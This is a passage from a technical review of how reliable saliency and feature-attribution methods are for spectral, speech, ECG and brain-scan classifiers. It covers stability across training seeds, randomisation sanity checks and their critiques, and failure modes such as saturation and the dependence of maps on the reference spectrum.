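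For real networks, the experimenter can remove the top zones in one model's map from that model and measure the effect, then repeat the test on the same model using a map borrowed from a model with another seed. If removing the zones in a model's own map consistently does more damage, the maps reflect real differences between the models. If removing the zones in borrowed maps does equal damage, and both do more than removing random zones of the same width, the maps share a useful core but their differences are uninformative about the individual models. If removing the zones in a model's own map does no more damage than removing random zones, the test provides no evidence that the map is faithful.

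The comparison should use deletion and insertion curves, because removing zones singly misses redundant peaks.

### Two crop models with the same seed

The best spectral example comes from satellite data with only ten broad bands. Tahiliani, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Explainability*, trained a network to map seven crops in France from images taken throughout the year. They trained it twice with the same code, settings and training seed. The runs still produced different networks, because some calculations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable. The two were almost equally accurate, with an average overlap between predicted and true crop areas of 0.9131 for run A and 0.9137 for run B.

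The Shapley rankings of the ten bands in runs A and B had a Spearman correlation of 0.92. But the top band changed from red in run A to a band at the edge of the near-infrared in run B, and one of the top five bands was different. The published rankings have a rank-biased overlap of only 0.53 at $p = 0.7$. Two more networks trained with other seeds also had different top fives, and only three bands were in the top five for all four networks.

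Tahiliani and colleagues tested each ranking on its own network by setting bands to zero:

| Ranking | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|
| Run A, Shapley | 0.076 | 0.635 |
| Run A, random | 0.259 | 0.259 |
| Run B, Shapley | 0.074 | 0.641 |
| Run B, random | 0.245 | 0.246 |

Both rankings easily beat a random order. The Shapley calculation fills bands with zeros, as this test does, which helps it here, but both rankings still beat random when the fill was the same band from another image. To check whether the swap was just sampling noise, Tahiliani and colleagues resampled the test images in whole patches of thousands of pixels. The two runs put the swapped bands in opposite orders, and in each run the 95% interval for the difference between them excluded zero.

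The evidence therefore suggests that the rankings differ because the networks themselves differ. Testing each run's ranking on the other run would have made this evidence stronger, although two such similar rankings would probably give similar curves.

The difference matters to anyone using the ranking to choose bands for a cheaper sensor. New networks trained on only run A's top five bands did worse than networks trained on its bottom five (0.889 against 0.905). For run B, the top five did better (0.905 against 0.898). Whether the top-ranked bands seemed more useful than the bottom-ranked ones therefore depended on which of two equally accurate networks the researchers had explained.

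### SHAPCA: explaining groups of correlated channels

Zhang, Rossberg and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPCA*, tried to make explanations of spectra more stable by grouping channels that vary together, even if they are far apart. Their method has four steps:

1. Compress each spectrum into ten components with sparse principal component analysis, which builds each component from a limited number of channels.
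2. Train a classifier on the ten component values.
3. Compute a SHAP score for each component.
4. Spread each score over the original channels in proportion to their absolute weights in that component.

They selected spectra of healthy tissue and potentially malignant lesions from a dataset of 484 Raman spectra taken inside the cheek. A second dataset has 5,215 diffuse reflectance spectra, which record light scattered back from a material, covering five animal tissues and bone cement. The classifiers were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and support vector machines, so the results may not carry over to neural networks.

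To measure consistency, Zhang and colleagues divided the training data into five parts and trained five models, each without one of the parts. They then compared the models' maps of the same test spectra. The test varies the training data and not only the seed, although any two models share three quarters of their data. The table gives the average correlation between maps of single spectra, and the accuracy of each classifier from a separate set of 100 runs:

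| Data and classifier | SHAP correlation | SHAPCA correlation | Accuracy on channels | Accuracy on components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raman, random forest | 0.568 | 0.615 | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Raman, support vector machine | −0.060 | 0.239 | 75.7% | 68.1% |
| Reflectance, random forest | 0.685 | 0.977 | 94.5% | 93.6% |
| Reflectance, support vector machine | 0.367 | 0.631 | 99.3% | 97.2% |

In every case, SHAPCA was more consistent but lost some accuracy. The gains for random forests were much larger on the reflectance data, which have broader peaks and stronger collinearity. Averaging the maps over each class gave the same pattern. For bone cement, the correlation rose from 0.300 with SHAP to 0.955 with SHAPCA. Zhang and colleagues point out that many parts of the spectrum distinguish cement from living tissue, so the choice of individual wavelengths is largely arbitrary, as in the two-channel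 problem.

Some of the improvement may come from the design of the comparison. SHAPCA and SHAP explain different classifiers, and the one SHAPCA explains may be more stable. Each SHAPCA map is also a mixture of only ten profiles. If the profiles barely change between training sets, the maps will share many shapes even when the component scores differ. Shuffling the component scores before spreading them over the channels would be a useful control.

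The low figures for support vector machines are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues explained these models with KernelSHAP and suggest that its sampling made the maps less stable. They did not rerun KernelSHAP on a fixed model, so the size of this effect is unknown. They also did not remove the highlighted channels to test whether either method's maps were faithful.

### Speech models and the size of a zone

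Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, ran a purer seed test. They fine-tuned a large speech network to identify the speaker, the speaker's gender, or the parts of a spoken command, using nine training seeds for each task, which gave 36 pairs of models per task. Accuracy was at least 99%, and the models agreed on nearly all predictions. All nine models started from the same pre-trained network, and Shen and colleagues kept its first layers fixed, so they had less freedom to differ than networks trained from scratch.

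Overlap was measured between the top 20% of each pair of maps, so random maps would score about 0.2. The median overlap was below 0.6 for nearly every method and task, whether the maps explained the sound wave, its spectrogram or the output of the network's first layers. Integrated gradients usually had the highest overlap. LIME was barely above chance in most cases, but some of its disagreement could have come from its own random sampling.

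Adding up the scores over 20-millisecond frames afterwards, or averaging them within each word, did not help, but removing whole words and scoring the effect did help on spoken commands, where specific words determine the answer. In the two-channel example, adding up scores works because the channels are perfectly interchangeable and the scores contain no noise. When tiny changes produce noisy scores, their sum or average may not match the effect of removing the whole zone. For spectra, this is a reason to perturb a whole peak at once, as zone-based SHAP does, rather than combine channel scores later.

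Speaker identity gave no such improvement. Shen and colleagues suggest that its cues are spread over the whole recording, so different models may use different cues.

### Different architectures

Changing the architecture is a harsher test than changing the seed. In Blake and colleagues' study of oesophageal tissue, a small convolutional network and a larger one highlighted different regions of the Raman spectrum. Both were trained on spectra from two instruments and tested on spectra from a third. The larger network had also been pretrained on bacterial spectra.

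Blake and colleagues tested each map on its own network:

| Network | Method | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | SHAP | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Small | Grad-CAM | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Small | Spec-ReX | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Larger | SHAP | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Larger | Grad-CAM | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Larger | Spec-ReX | 0.69 | 0.58 |

SHAP and Spec-ReX scored about as well on one network as on the other, which is consistent with the networks using different regions and the maps showing this correctly. Grad-CAM's curves give little reason to trust its maps of either network. But without testing a random ranking or swapping maps between the networks, we can't tell whether any method's maps show what the networks used. Blake and colleagues also did not retrain either network with new seeds, and two copies of the small network might have differed as much from each other as from the larger one.

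An earlier Raman study, *Stratification of tumour cell radiation response and metabolic signatures visualization* (Fuentes, Milligan and colleagues, 2024), found much better agreement. It examined lung, breast and prostate cancer cells three days after a radiation dose of 6 to 10 grays, and reports that the same peaks were active in the average Grad-CAM maps from all four of its convolutional networks.

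The four networks had similar designs. Each had two convolutional layers, with 32 to 128 filters per layer and filters five to seven channels wide, and one also had a small extra dense layer. Fuentes and colleagues compared the maps by eye, after averaging over many cells had removed much of the variation between single spectra. Grad-CAM's maps are also coarse, which makes it easier for two networks to appear to highlight the same peak. The result shows that modest design changes need not alter an average map, but it does not contradict the oesophageal study, in which the networks differed far more.

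### Twelve methods on electrocardiograms

The fullest seed test on one-dimensional signals used electrocardiograms, which are voltage traces of the heartbeat, not spectra. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (*Signal or noise?*, 2026) used 873,710 recordings, each reduced to one typical beat in eight leads. For each of nine diagnostic classes, such as atrial fibrillation, they trained a convolutional network with ten different seeds, making 90 models. They applied 12 attribution methods to 1,351 test recordings from 250 patients who were not in the training data.

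The models were accurate, with an average AUC above 0.95 for every class. For most methods, the average correlation between maps from different seeds was between 0.41 and 0.65. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a modified gradient, had the lowest at 0.29, and SmoothGrad had the highest at 0.82. Grad-CAM's correlation varied the most from case to case, with a standard deviation of 0.39. Averaged over the methods, the correlation ranged only from 0.54 to 0.62 across the nine classes, so the choice of method affected it more than the diagnosis did.

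Arends and colleagues argue that functionally equivalent models should have similar maps. This applies to models that give the same output for every possible input, which equal accuracy does not establish. For example, the models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ agree on every real spectrum, because the two channels are always equal there, but disagree on any input where the channels differ. Their maps should therefore differ, and the heart models may be a similar case.

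Different methods applied to the same model often disagreed too. Within the group of methods that compare the input with a reference, correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.96, and were highest between gradient SHAP and a smoothed form of integrated gradients. Correlations between groups were uniformly low. Gradient times input resembled integrated gradients more than it resembled the plain gradient, presumably because gradient times input and integrated gradients both multiply by the size of the signal. Low agreement does not show which method is wrong, because the methods may measure different quantities.

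On the crop data, collinearity caused much of the disagreement. The average rank correlation between gradient SHAP and occlusion was 0.16 on the original bands. Tahiliani and colleagues then trained a network on ten uncorrelated combinations of the bands, and the correlation rose to 0.61.

### Were the stable methods also faithful?

Arends and colleagues tested the electrocardiogram maps with a variant of ROAD. They replaced the highest-ranked 1% of the points with interpolated values plus noise, and repeated this until they had replaced 30%. Lower values in the table mean that the method found points on which the model depended more:

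| Method | AUC after replacing 30% |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
| DeepLiftSHAP, gradient times input, plain gradient | about 0.65 |
| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

Filling the points ranked highest by SmoothGrad, the most stable method, reduced the models to guessing, while filling those ranked highest by Grad-CAM, whose stability varied most, had little effect. This suggests a link between stability and faithfulness, but the test may favour SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad uses gradients, which are largest where a small change to the input most affects the output, and the fill adds random changes at those points. A model can be very sensitive to noise at a point that contributes little to its usual prediction. The paper also gives no result for a random ranking, so it is unclear how much of the damage would occur if the same noise were added at random points.

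Stability across training seeds does not by itself show that a map is faithful to the network. A map of peak heights would be identical for every seed because it ignores the network. Some of SmoothGrad's stability may have a similar cause, since its maps still resembled the originals after Arends and colleagues randomised the network's weights. The crop rankings, by contrast, changed with retraining but still passed deletion and insertion tests on the networks they came from.

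### What an average over seeds hides

For many methods, the average of several maps has an exact meaning. Plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and exact SHAP are all linear in the model's output. If $a(f)$ is the map of model $f$, and the reference or fill stays the same, then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} a(f_m) = a\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m\Bigr)$$

The average map is therefore the map of an ensemble that averages the models' outputs. It suits a laboratory that uses the whole ensemble, but may be wrong for each individual model. In the two-channel example, the average gives each channel a score of $u/2$, although each model uses only one channel. The equation fails if the researcher takes absolute values before averaging, and for Grad-CAM, which sets negative values to zero separately for each model.

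Averaging does make a ranking more repeatable. Caraker and colleagues recommend it for this purpose, accepting that equivalent features will end up tied. Suppose that the scores of two zones differ by $\Delta$ on average, and that this difference varies between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the variation follows a bell curve, an average over $M$ models puts the zones in the wrong order with probability

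$$\Phi\Bigl(-\frac{\sqrt{M}\,\Delta}{\sigma}\Bigr)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping this below 5% requires about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, which is the number that Caraker and colleagues recommend. If $\Delta$ is half of $\sigma$, that means 11 models. With three, as in the plant-trait study, the order would be wrong 19% of the time.

Averaging attribution maps hides differences between networks, however many networks are included. If five networks use only peak A and five use only peak B, the average map is the same as for ten networks that all use both peaks equally. Removing peak A would disable half of the networks in the first group but weaken every network in the second. Scores with opposite signs can also cancel, so a zone important to every network disappears from the average.

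Lopatin and colleagues' carotenoid map is an average over three networks, so it could hide differences between them. All three may have relied on chlorophyll in the same way, or each may have relied on a different substitute for the weak carotenoid signal. Mapping each network separately and running an ablation on each would distinguish these possibilities.

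## Randomised weights and labels

A map can be stable across training seeds because it hardly depends on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and tried them on photographs and other images. The weight randomisation check replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, and the label randomisation check trains a second network on shuffled labels. If the maps don't change, they can't show what the original network learned.

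Passos recommends such checks for near-infrared networks, but none of the studies of chemical spectra described above reports a full version of either check. The experimental evidence below therefore comes from photographs, medical images, electrocardiograms and brain scans.

### Randomising the weights from the output towards the input

The small network that classified nine medicines has four layers with trainable weights: two convolutional layers, a dense layer and the last layer. On that network, the check would have seven steps:

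1. Make an attribution map of each test spectrum with the trained network.
2. Replace the last layer's weights with random numbers, drawn as they would be at the start of training.
3. Make the maps again for the same spectra and the same class.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.
5. Randomise the dense layer as well, then the second convolutional layer, then the first, and repeat steps 3 and 4 each time.
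6. Plot the average similarity against the number of randomised layers.
7. Repeat the check with several sets of random weights.

The curve starts at 1 and should fall quickly, along with the network's accuracy, if the maps depend on the weights. In a variant of the check, the experimenter randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained to find out which layers the maps depend on.

Repeating the check matters because smooth maps can resemble each other by chance. In the medicine network, each position that reaches the dense layer draws on about 25 of the 1,451 channels, so a map has roughly 58 independent parts. Correlations between unrelated maps with that many parts have a standard deviation of about 0.13, so a single correlation of 0.2 is weak evidence that two maps are related. Averaging over many test spectra helps less than it seems to, because all the maps from one randomised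 network depend on the same random weights.

### Training on shuffled labels

The label randomisation check has four steps:

1. Shuffle the labels of the training spectra, which keeps the size of each class the same.
2. Train a new network of the same design until it has memorised the shuffled labels.
3. Confirm that its accuracy on new spectra is no better than chance.
4. Explain the same test spectra with both networks and compare the maps.

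Adebayo and colleagues trained the network on shuffled labels until its training accuracy exceeded 95%. This threshold matters because a network that has memorised very little may produce noisy maps, which would differ from the originals simply because the network had learned so little.

A laboratory that measured each sample several times can shuffle the labels between individual spectra or between whole samples. If it shuffles them between spectra, nearly identical spectra get different labels, and the network can memorise them only by their noise. If it shuffles them between samples, the network can use chemical differences between samples, which is closer to the original task.

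The check also needs a comparison with ordinary retraining. For most methods in the electrocardiogram study, changing only the training seed lowered the average correlation between maps to 0.41–0.65. A correlation of 0.5 between the original maps and those from a network trained on shuffled labels would therefore not be evidence that the labels mattered. The correlation should be clearly lower than that between maps from two networks trained on the correct labels.

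### The original results on images

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of a large photograph classifier in 17 stages and also tested smaller networks on images of digits and clothing. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, so they passed the check. Guided backpropagation, which works like the plain gradient but sets negative values to zero at every activation function during the backward pass, produced maps that hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, hardly changed either.

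Maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation between absolute scores stayed high. But the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

The label check gave similar results. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. However, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit, and the digit's shape was still clear in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input. An analyst could easily have mistaken these maps for those of a properly trained network.

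Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that failed with the output of an edge detector, and they looked strikingly similar. An edge detector doesn't use a network, but it can still highlight parts of a photograph that seem relevant to the image's class.

### Why tall peaks stay tall under random weights

The mixed result for gradient times input follows from its formula, and the effect can be strong on spectra. In a linear model the score of channel $i$ is $a_i = w_i x_i$, the weight times the intensity. Replacing the weights with random ones gives $a'_i = w'_i x_i$. For positive intensities,

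$$\log|a_i| = \log|w_i| + \log x_i, \qquad \log|a'_i| = \log|w'_i| + \log x_i$$

The two maps share the term $\log x_i$. Suppose that both sets of weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, and let $V$ be the variance of $\log x_i$ across the channels. The logarithm of the size of such a weight has a variance of $\pi^2/8$, or about 1.23, whatever the scale of the weights, because rescaling them only adds a constant to the logarithm. The expected correlation between the two log-magnitude maps is therefore about

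$$\frac{V}{V + \pi^2/8} \approx \frac{V}{V + 1.23}$$

| Standard deviation of log intensity | Typical factor between a channel and the geometric mean | Correlation between the maps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.76 |

With a standard deviation of 1.5, the correlation is about 0.65 even though the two models share no weights. If the scores keep their signs, the average correlation is zero, because the random weights make positive and negative signs equally likely. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs.

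The effect occurs even without the logarithm. In the made-up spectrum from the ablation section, with 50 channels at 10, 50 at 5 and 900 at zero, the absolute scores under two independent sets of normally distributed weights correlate at about 0.61.

Preprocessing changes the size of the effect. If small peaks sit on a fluorescent background ten times their height, the logarithms of the intensities hardly vary and the correlation is below 0.01. Subtracting the background increases $V$ and can make the maps look alike. Centring doesn't remove the effect. If the centred values across a spectrum are normally distributed, the variance of their log magnitudes is $\pi^2/8$, so the correlation is 0.5. Integrated gradients behaves the same way in a linear model, except that the difference from the reference spectrum replaces the intensity.

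### A control for intensity

The matching control measures how much similarity the intensities alone produce. The experimenter multiplies a test spectrum separately by two independent sets of random numbers, each about as smooth as the network's gradients, and compares the two products using the same similarity measure as the check. Repeating this a few hundred times gives a range of similarities. If the similarity between the trained and randomised networks' maps falls within that range, the intensities are enough to explain it. If it is higher, something besides the intensities is also making the maps similar.

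Adebayo and colleagues made this kind of comparison on images and found that the structure of the input dominated the product of input and gradient, especially in images with large empty areas. A baseline-corrected Raman spectrum with a few narrow peaks is similarly empty over most of its range.

A second control is to leave the multiplier out. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) did this for integrated gradients in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, averaging the gradients without multiplying by the difference from the reference. On photographs, the maps then looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their structural similarity to the originals was almost half that of maps made with the multiplier. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier.

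On text, both versions changed when Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised the weights. A language model represents each word by a long list of numbers, and they added up the signed scores over each list, so positive and negative scores largely cancelled. Adding up scores within spectral zones would not help as much. With independent random weights of equal spread, the total for a zone has a typical size proportional to

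$$\sqrt{\sum_{i \in Z} x_i^2}$$

so zones with tall peaks still tend to have the largest totals.

### Untrained filters can mark peaks

Plain gradients contain no multiplier, but the design of a convolutional network can give them structure before any training. Take a network that applies one slope filter, with weights −1, 0 and 1, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest:

$$f(x) = \sum_j \max(0,\ x_{j+1} - x_{j-1})$$

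Let $s_j$ be 1 where the signal is rising and 0 elsewhere. The gradient is

$$g_i = s_{i-1} - s_{i+1}$$

The gradient is 0 on both flanks of a peak, because the two terms are both 1 and cancel where the signal rises, and are both 0 where it falls. At the top of a peak the signal rises on one side and falls on the other, so the gradient is 1. At the bottom of a valley it is −1. Reversing or rescaling the filter changes only the size of these nonzero gradients. The map therefore marks every peak and valley even though the network has learned nothing.

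Random filters rarely detect only slopes, but Adebayo and colleagues derived the general result for images. In a network with one convolutional layer, the pattern of active units around a pixel determines its gradient, and that pattern changes at edges. In a deeper network, random weights in later layers would change the sizes and signs of the marks on the map, so a map of absolute gradients would keep more of the structure than a signed one.

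### Electrocardiograms

Arends and colleagues ran the weight check on only one of their 90 networks, an atrial fibrillation detector, to save computing time. They randomised its 22 convolutional layers progressively from the output to the input and measured the Pearson correlation between the new maps and the original ones.

For all 12 methods, the correlation fell within the first three steps, at the same rate as the network's AUC. For most methods it ended near zero, but for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation it declined more slowly and did not quite reach zero even when the whole network was random. Arends and colleagues conclude that the maps from these three methods do not depend entirely on what the network learned.

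Plain gradients and SmoothGrad had done well on photographs, so passing the test on photographs does not mean a method will pass on one-dimensional signals. Steep parts of the heartbeat could produce large gradients in both trained and untrained networks, which would explain the remaining correlation if the maps contained absolute gradients.

The Pearson correlation for gradient times input ended near zero, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If the scores kept their signs, the correlation would have fallen to zero even with the tall waves of the heartbeat still dominating the map. A doctor looking at a heat map of absolute values might then have seen little change.

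### A label check on brain scans

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, ran both checks on networks trained on functional MRI scans of brain activity. The data are three-dimensional, but neighbouring points are strongly correlated, as in spectra. The networks had to identify whether a person was experiencing physical pain or social rejection, which of five movements they were making, or which of four kinds of picture they were looking at.

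For the label check, Thomas and colleagues trained on shuffled labels for 1,000 passes through the data, compared with at most 100 for the original networks:

| Task | Chance level | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, shuffled labels | Validation accuracy, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain or rejection | 50% | 89.3% | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| Movement | 20% | 96.2% | 76.0% | 22.5% |
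| Type of picture | 25% | 77.8% | 84.0% | 17.5% |

The networks had memorised most of the shuffled labels but were close to chance on other scans, as the check requires. None reached the 95% training accuracy that Adebayo and colleagues had set as a minimum, and the movement network was well short of it.

Thomas and colleagues compared the maps using mutual information. They also ran an ablation test, setting the highest-scoring points to zero until accuracy fell to chance. The methods fell into four groups. DeepLift compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input and passes the differences back to the input. DeepLift SHAP averages the results over many reference inputs.

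| Methods | Ablation | Both randomisation checks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLift, integrated gradients, LRP, gradient times input | better | worse |
| DeepLift SHAP | better | better |
| Plain gradient, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | worse | better |
| SmoothGrad | worse | worse |

Four of the five methods that did well on ablation therefore did poorly on both randomisation checks. Multiplying by the signal may explain much of this. Methods that do so give higher scores to points where the signal is strong, which helps them in an ablation test that sets points to zero. The multiplication also keeps their maps similar after randomisation. DeepLift SHAP is an exception that this explanation does not cover.

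The grades are also relative. Thomas and colleagues gave a method a good grade on a check if its maps changed clearly more than DeepLift's. DeepLift therefore could not have passed, and a poor grade for another method does not mean that its maps were unaffected by the weights or labels.

Guided backpropagation did well here but failed on photographs and, to a lesser extent, on electrocardiograms. The data, networks and similarity measures all differed, so it is unclear which of them changed the result.

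### The similarity measure can decide the verdict

Mutual information detects any relation between two maps, even if the scores are related only in size and not in sign. It can therefore detect the intensity pattern that two gradient times input maps share, while Pearson correlation misses it if the scores keep their signs. This may be why gradient times input ended near zero on the electrocardiograms but did poorly on the brain scans.

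*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) trained small transformers on seven medical image sets and compared attribution maps for 28 images before and after randomising all the weights. The networks split each image into 196 patches and score each one as part of their prediction, and these scores form a built-in attribution map. The table compares this map with three other methods. Lower values mean that the map changed more, and two unrelated rankings would have a top-10% overlap of about 0.10.

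| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

Randomising the trained weights barely changed the built-in map and RISE as measured by cosine similarity, but their top-10% overlap was about what two unrelated rankings would have. Angelakis calls integrated gradients the most clearly sensitive method on every measure, but its overlap was the highest of these four methods, meaning it changed least by that measure.

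Cosine similarity is misleading here because, unlike correlation, it does not subtract each map's average. For two unrelated maps with positive scores, it is about

$$\frac{1}{1 + c^2}$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, here taken to be equal for both maps. If the scores vary by 20% around their mean, the cosine is 0.96 although the maps have nothing in common. A smooth map of a spectrum with no negative scores could easily produce such a value.

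A study of spectra should therefore choose its measure before running the check, based on how people will read the map. If chemists will look only at the five highest zones, the study should measure the overlap of the top five. If they will look at a coloured plot of absolute scores, it should compare absolute scores.

### Objections to the checks

Later critics accepted that maps should depend on the model but disputed whether these checks measure that dependence well. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to starting at the output because the early layers stay trained until the end, and units with large activations probably still contribute strongly when the weights above them are random. The intensity formula also applies here. If unit $k$ has activation $A_k$ and the last layer gives it a random weight $v_k$, its contribution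 is $v_k A_k$, so $V$ becomes the variance of the log activations. Some similarity between the maps before and after randomisation is then correct, because those units do drive the randomised network.

When the linear model's weights are randomised, the product $w'_i x_i$ is exactly what channel $i$ contributes to the output. The maps before and after randomisation are each faithful to their own model, yet their log magnitudes can have a correlation of 0.65. A test that requires similarity to fall to zero would therefore reject a correct method.

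Randomising a network from the input layer onwards destroys its trained features at once, but the attribution maps may still resemble the originals for other reasons. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, randomised a photograph classifier in this order and explained its predictions using wavelet coefficients, which describe an image's detail at different scales. The correlation with the original maps fell significantly, but less for their version of integrated gradients than for their version of SmoothGrad. They point out that even random networks favour coarse patterns over fine ones. In a spectrum, the equivalent would be a preference for broad bands, which a trained and an untrained network might share.

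In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that some of the original failures may be due to the tasks rather than the attribution methods. The same problem could easily arise with spectra. A network that memorises shuffled labels has to tell individual samples apart, and it may use the same variable peaks that the original network used to separate the real classes. Faithful maps of the two networks would then look alike.

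Planted peaks could avoid this. A small peak would determine the class, while a tall peak would vary at random in every class. A network trained on the true labels would have to use the small peak, while one trained on shuffled labels could use the tall peak to recognise individual spectra. A faithful method should give different maps for the two networks, and a method that follows intensity should highlight the tall peak in both. Ablation would confirm which peaks each network had learned to use.

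*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revised versions of the weight check. The first averages maps over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, so that noise in the maps affects the result less. The second uses no similarity measure. It randomises the whole network at once and measures whether the maps become more complex, on the assumption that an untrained network's maps should be less orderly.

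*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares both the maps and the calculations behind them. It treats LRP as a set of weighted paths from a network's output back to its input, and measures how much the distribution of paths changes when the weights change. In tests on photographs, the distribution changed sharply as soon as one layer was randomised, but the final maps of a fully randomised transformer still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals. LRP was using the weights, but adding up the paths at each pixel hid much of the change. The paper still counts this as a failure of the map, which is reasonable because most users see only the map.

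These objections weaken the checks as a way of ranking methods, but Adebayo and colleagues wanted a way to rule out a method for a particular purpose and did not present the checks as "a verdict on existing methods". A map that is identical for a trained and an untrained network cannot help anyone find out what the training achieved, whichever measure or order of layers the experimenter chooses. The objections apply to maps that keep only part of their structure after randomisation.

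Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them completely. Binder and colleagues showed that maps of pure noise do very well, because they never resemble the originals. Rerunning the explainer on the unchanged network exposes ordinary noise, which changes between runs, but a repeatable method can also pass without being faithful. For example, a method could use the network's weights only to seed a random number generator and then give every channel a random score. Its maps would be the same on every run and would change completely with new weights or labels, but would contain no information about which channels the network uses.

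Passing a randomisation test may therefore be necessary for faithfulness, but it is not sufficient. Grad-CAM may be an example of a method that passes without being faithful. In the electrocardiogram study, its maps lost their correlation with the originals when Arends and colleagues randomised the weights, but replacing the points it ranked highest had little effect on the trained networks in the ROAD test.

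## How saliency methods fail on spectra

An attribution method's failures are often predictable from its formula, and a calculation with one or two peaks is enough to show them. For example, some maps follow the signal's intensity regardless of the model's weights. The failures below have other causes.

### Saturation

A two-class network converts a raw score $z$ into a probability with the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, whose slope is $p(1-p)$. At a probability of 0.999 the slope is about 0.001, so the gradient of the probability is close to zero even at a decisive peak. Suppose $z = 10h - 3.1$, where $h$ is the height of one peak. With $h = 1$ the probability is 0.999, and gradient times input gives the peak a score of only 0.01, although removing the peak lowers the probability to 0.04.

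The final sigmoid multiplies every channel's gradient by the same factor, so it shrinks the values in a single spectrum's map without changing the map's shape. However, it distorts the average when researchers combine maps without rescaling them first. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but about 0.001 at 0.999, so one spectrum at 0.5 counts as much as 250 similar spectra at 0.999. The average therefore mostly describes the spectra the network was unsure about.

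Saturation inside the network can also change the shape of the attribution map. For example, a network might compute the score $5\min(1, A) + 0.5B$ from a spectrum with peaks $A = 2$ and $B = 1$. The gradient is 0 for peak A and 0.5 for peak B, although removing A lowers the score by 5 and removing B lowers it by only 0.5.

Passos lists saturation among the weaknesses of gradient maps but reports no experiment. A recent astronomical study contains a clear case. In *Towards the Habitable Worlds Observatory*, Barbosa, Estrela and colleagues (2026) trained networks for two telescope designs to estimate the gases on Earth-like planets from simulated spectra of reflected starlight. The last step for each gas sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Planets modelled on Archean Earth have no oxygen, and one network's oxygen output was exactly 0 for all 3,353 Archean test spectra. A tiny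 change to a channel leaves such an output at 0, so plain gradient maps of these correct predictions would be blank.

Ablation reveals saturation because it measures the effect of a large change. The simplest remedy is to differentiate the raw score instead of the probability, but this doesn't fix saturation in earlier layers. With several classes, it can also make a peak look important when the peak raises two classes' raw scores equally and so doesn't help the network choose between them. Integrated gradients, which Barbosa and colleagues used, handles both kinds of saturation. In the example with two peaks and an all-zero reference, it gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 0.5. However, the map then depends on the reference spectrum.

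### Missing peaks and the reference spectrum

Integrated gradients multiplies each channel's accumulated gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the spectrum and the reference. A channel that equals the reference therefore gets exactly zero, however much the model relies on it. Suppose a model recognises a pure drug by the absence of a contaminant's peak, with the output $f = 1 - h$. For a pure sample the output is 1, and the score of the empty place depends entirely on the reference:

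| Reference spectrum | Peak height in the reference | Score of the empty place |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 0 |
| Average of a dataset in which half the samples are contaminated | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A contaminated sample | 1 | 1 |

The whole map is blank with the all-zero reference. Occlusion with a flat fill has the same problem. With the dataset average as the reference, the problem instead affects samples with an average amount of contaminant, which get a score of zero at the contaminant's peak.

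Barbosa and colleagues used a reference spectrum that was flat within each of the instrument's three wavelength ranges, at the average brightness of the training data. In the oxygen maps for Archean spectra, the largest attribution was still near 762 nm, where oxygen absorbs on the modern Earth. Neither the Archean spectra nor the flat reference has an oxygen band, so the difference between them there reflects how bright the planet is at that wavelength, even though the map appears to show the network responding to the missing band.

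The published sums also suggest that the reference was far from neutral. For one telescope, the sum of the oxygen scores averaged −0.32 for Archean planets, whose output was almost always 0. Since the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the network must have given the flat spectrum an oxygen output of about 0.32. The sum for modern planets averaged +0.14, which implies an average output of about 0.46. The map therefore distributes less than a third of that output among the channels, and the rest is the network's output for a flat spectrum unlike any planet's.

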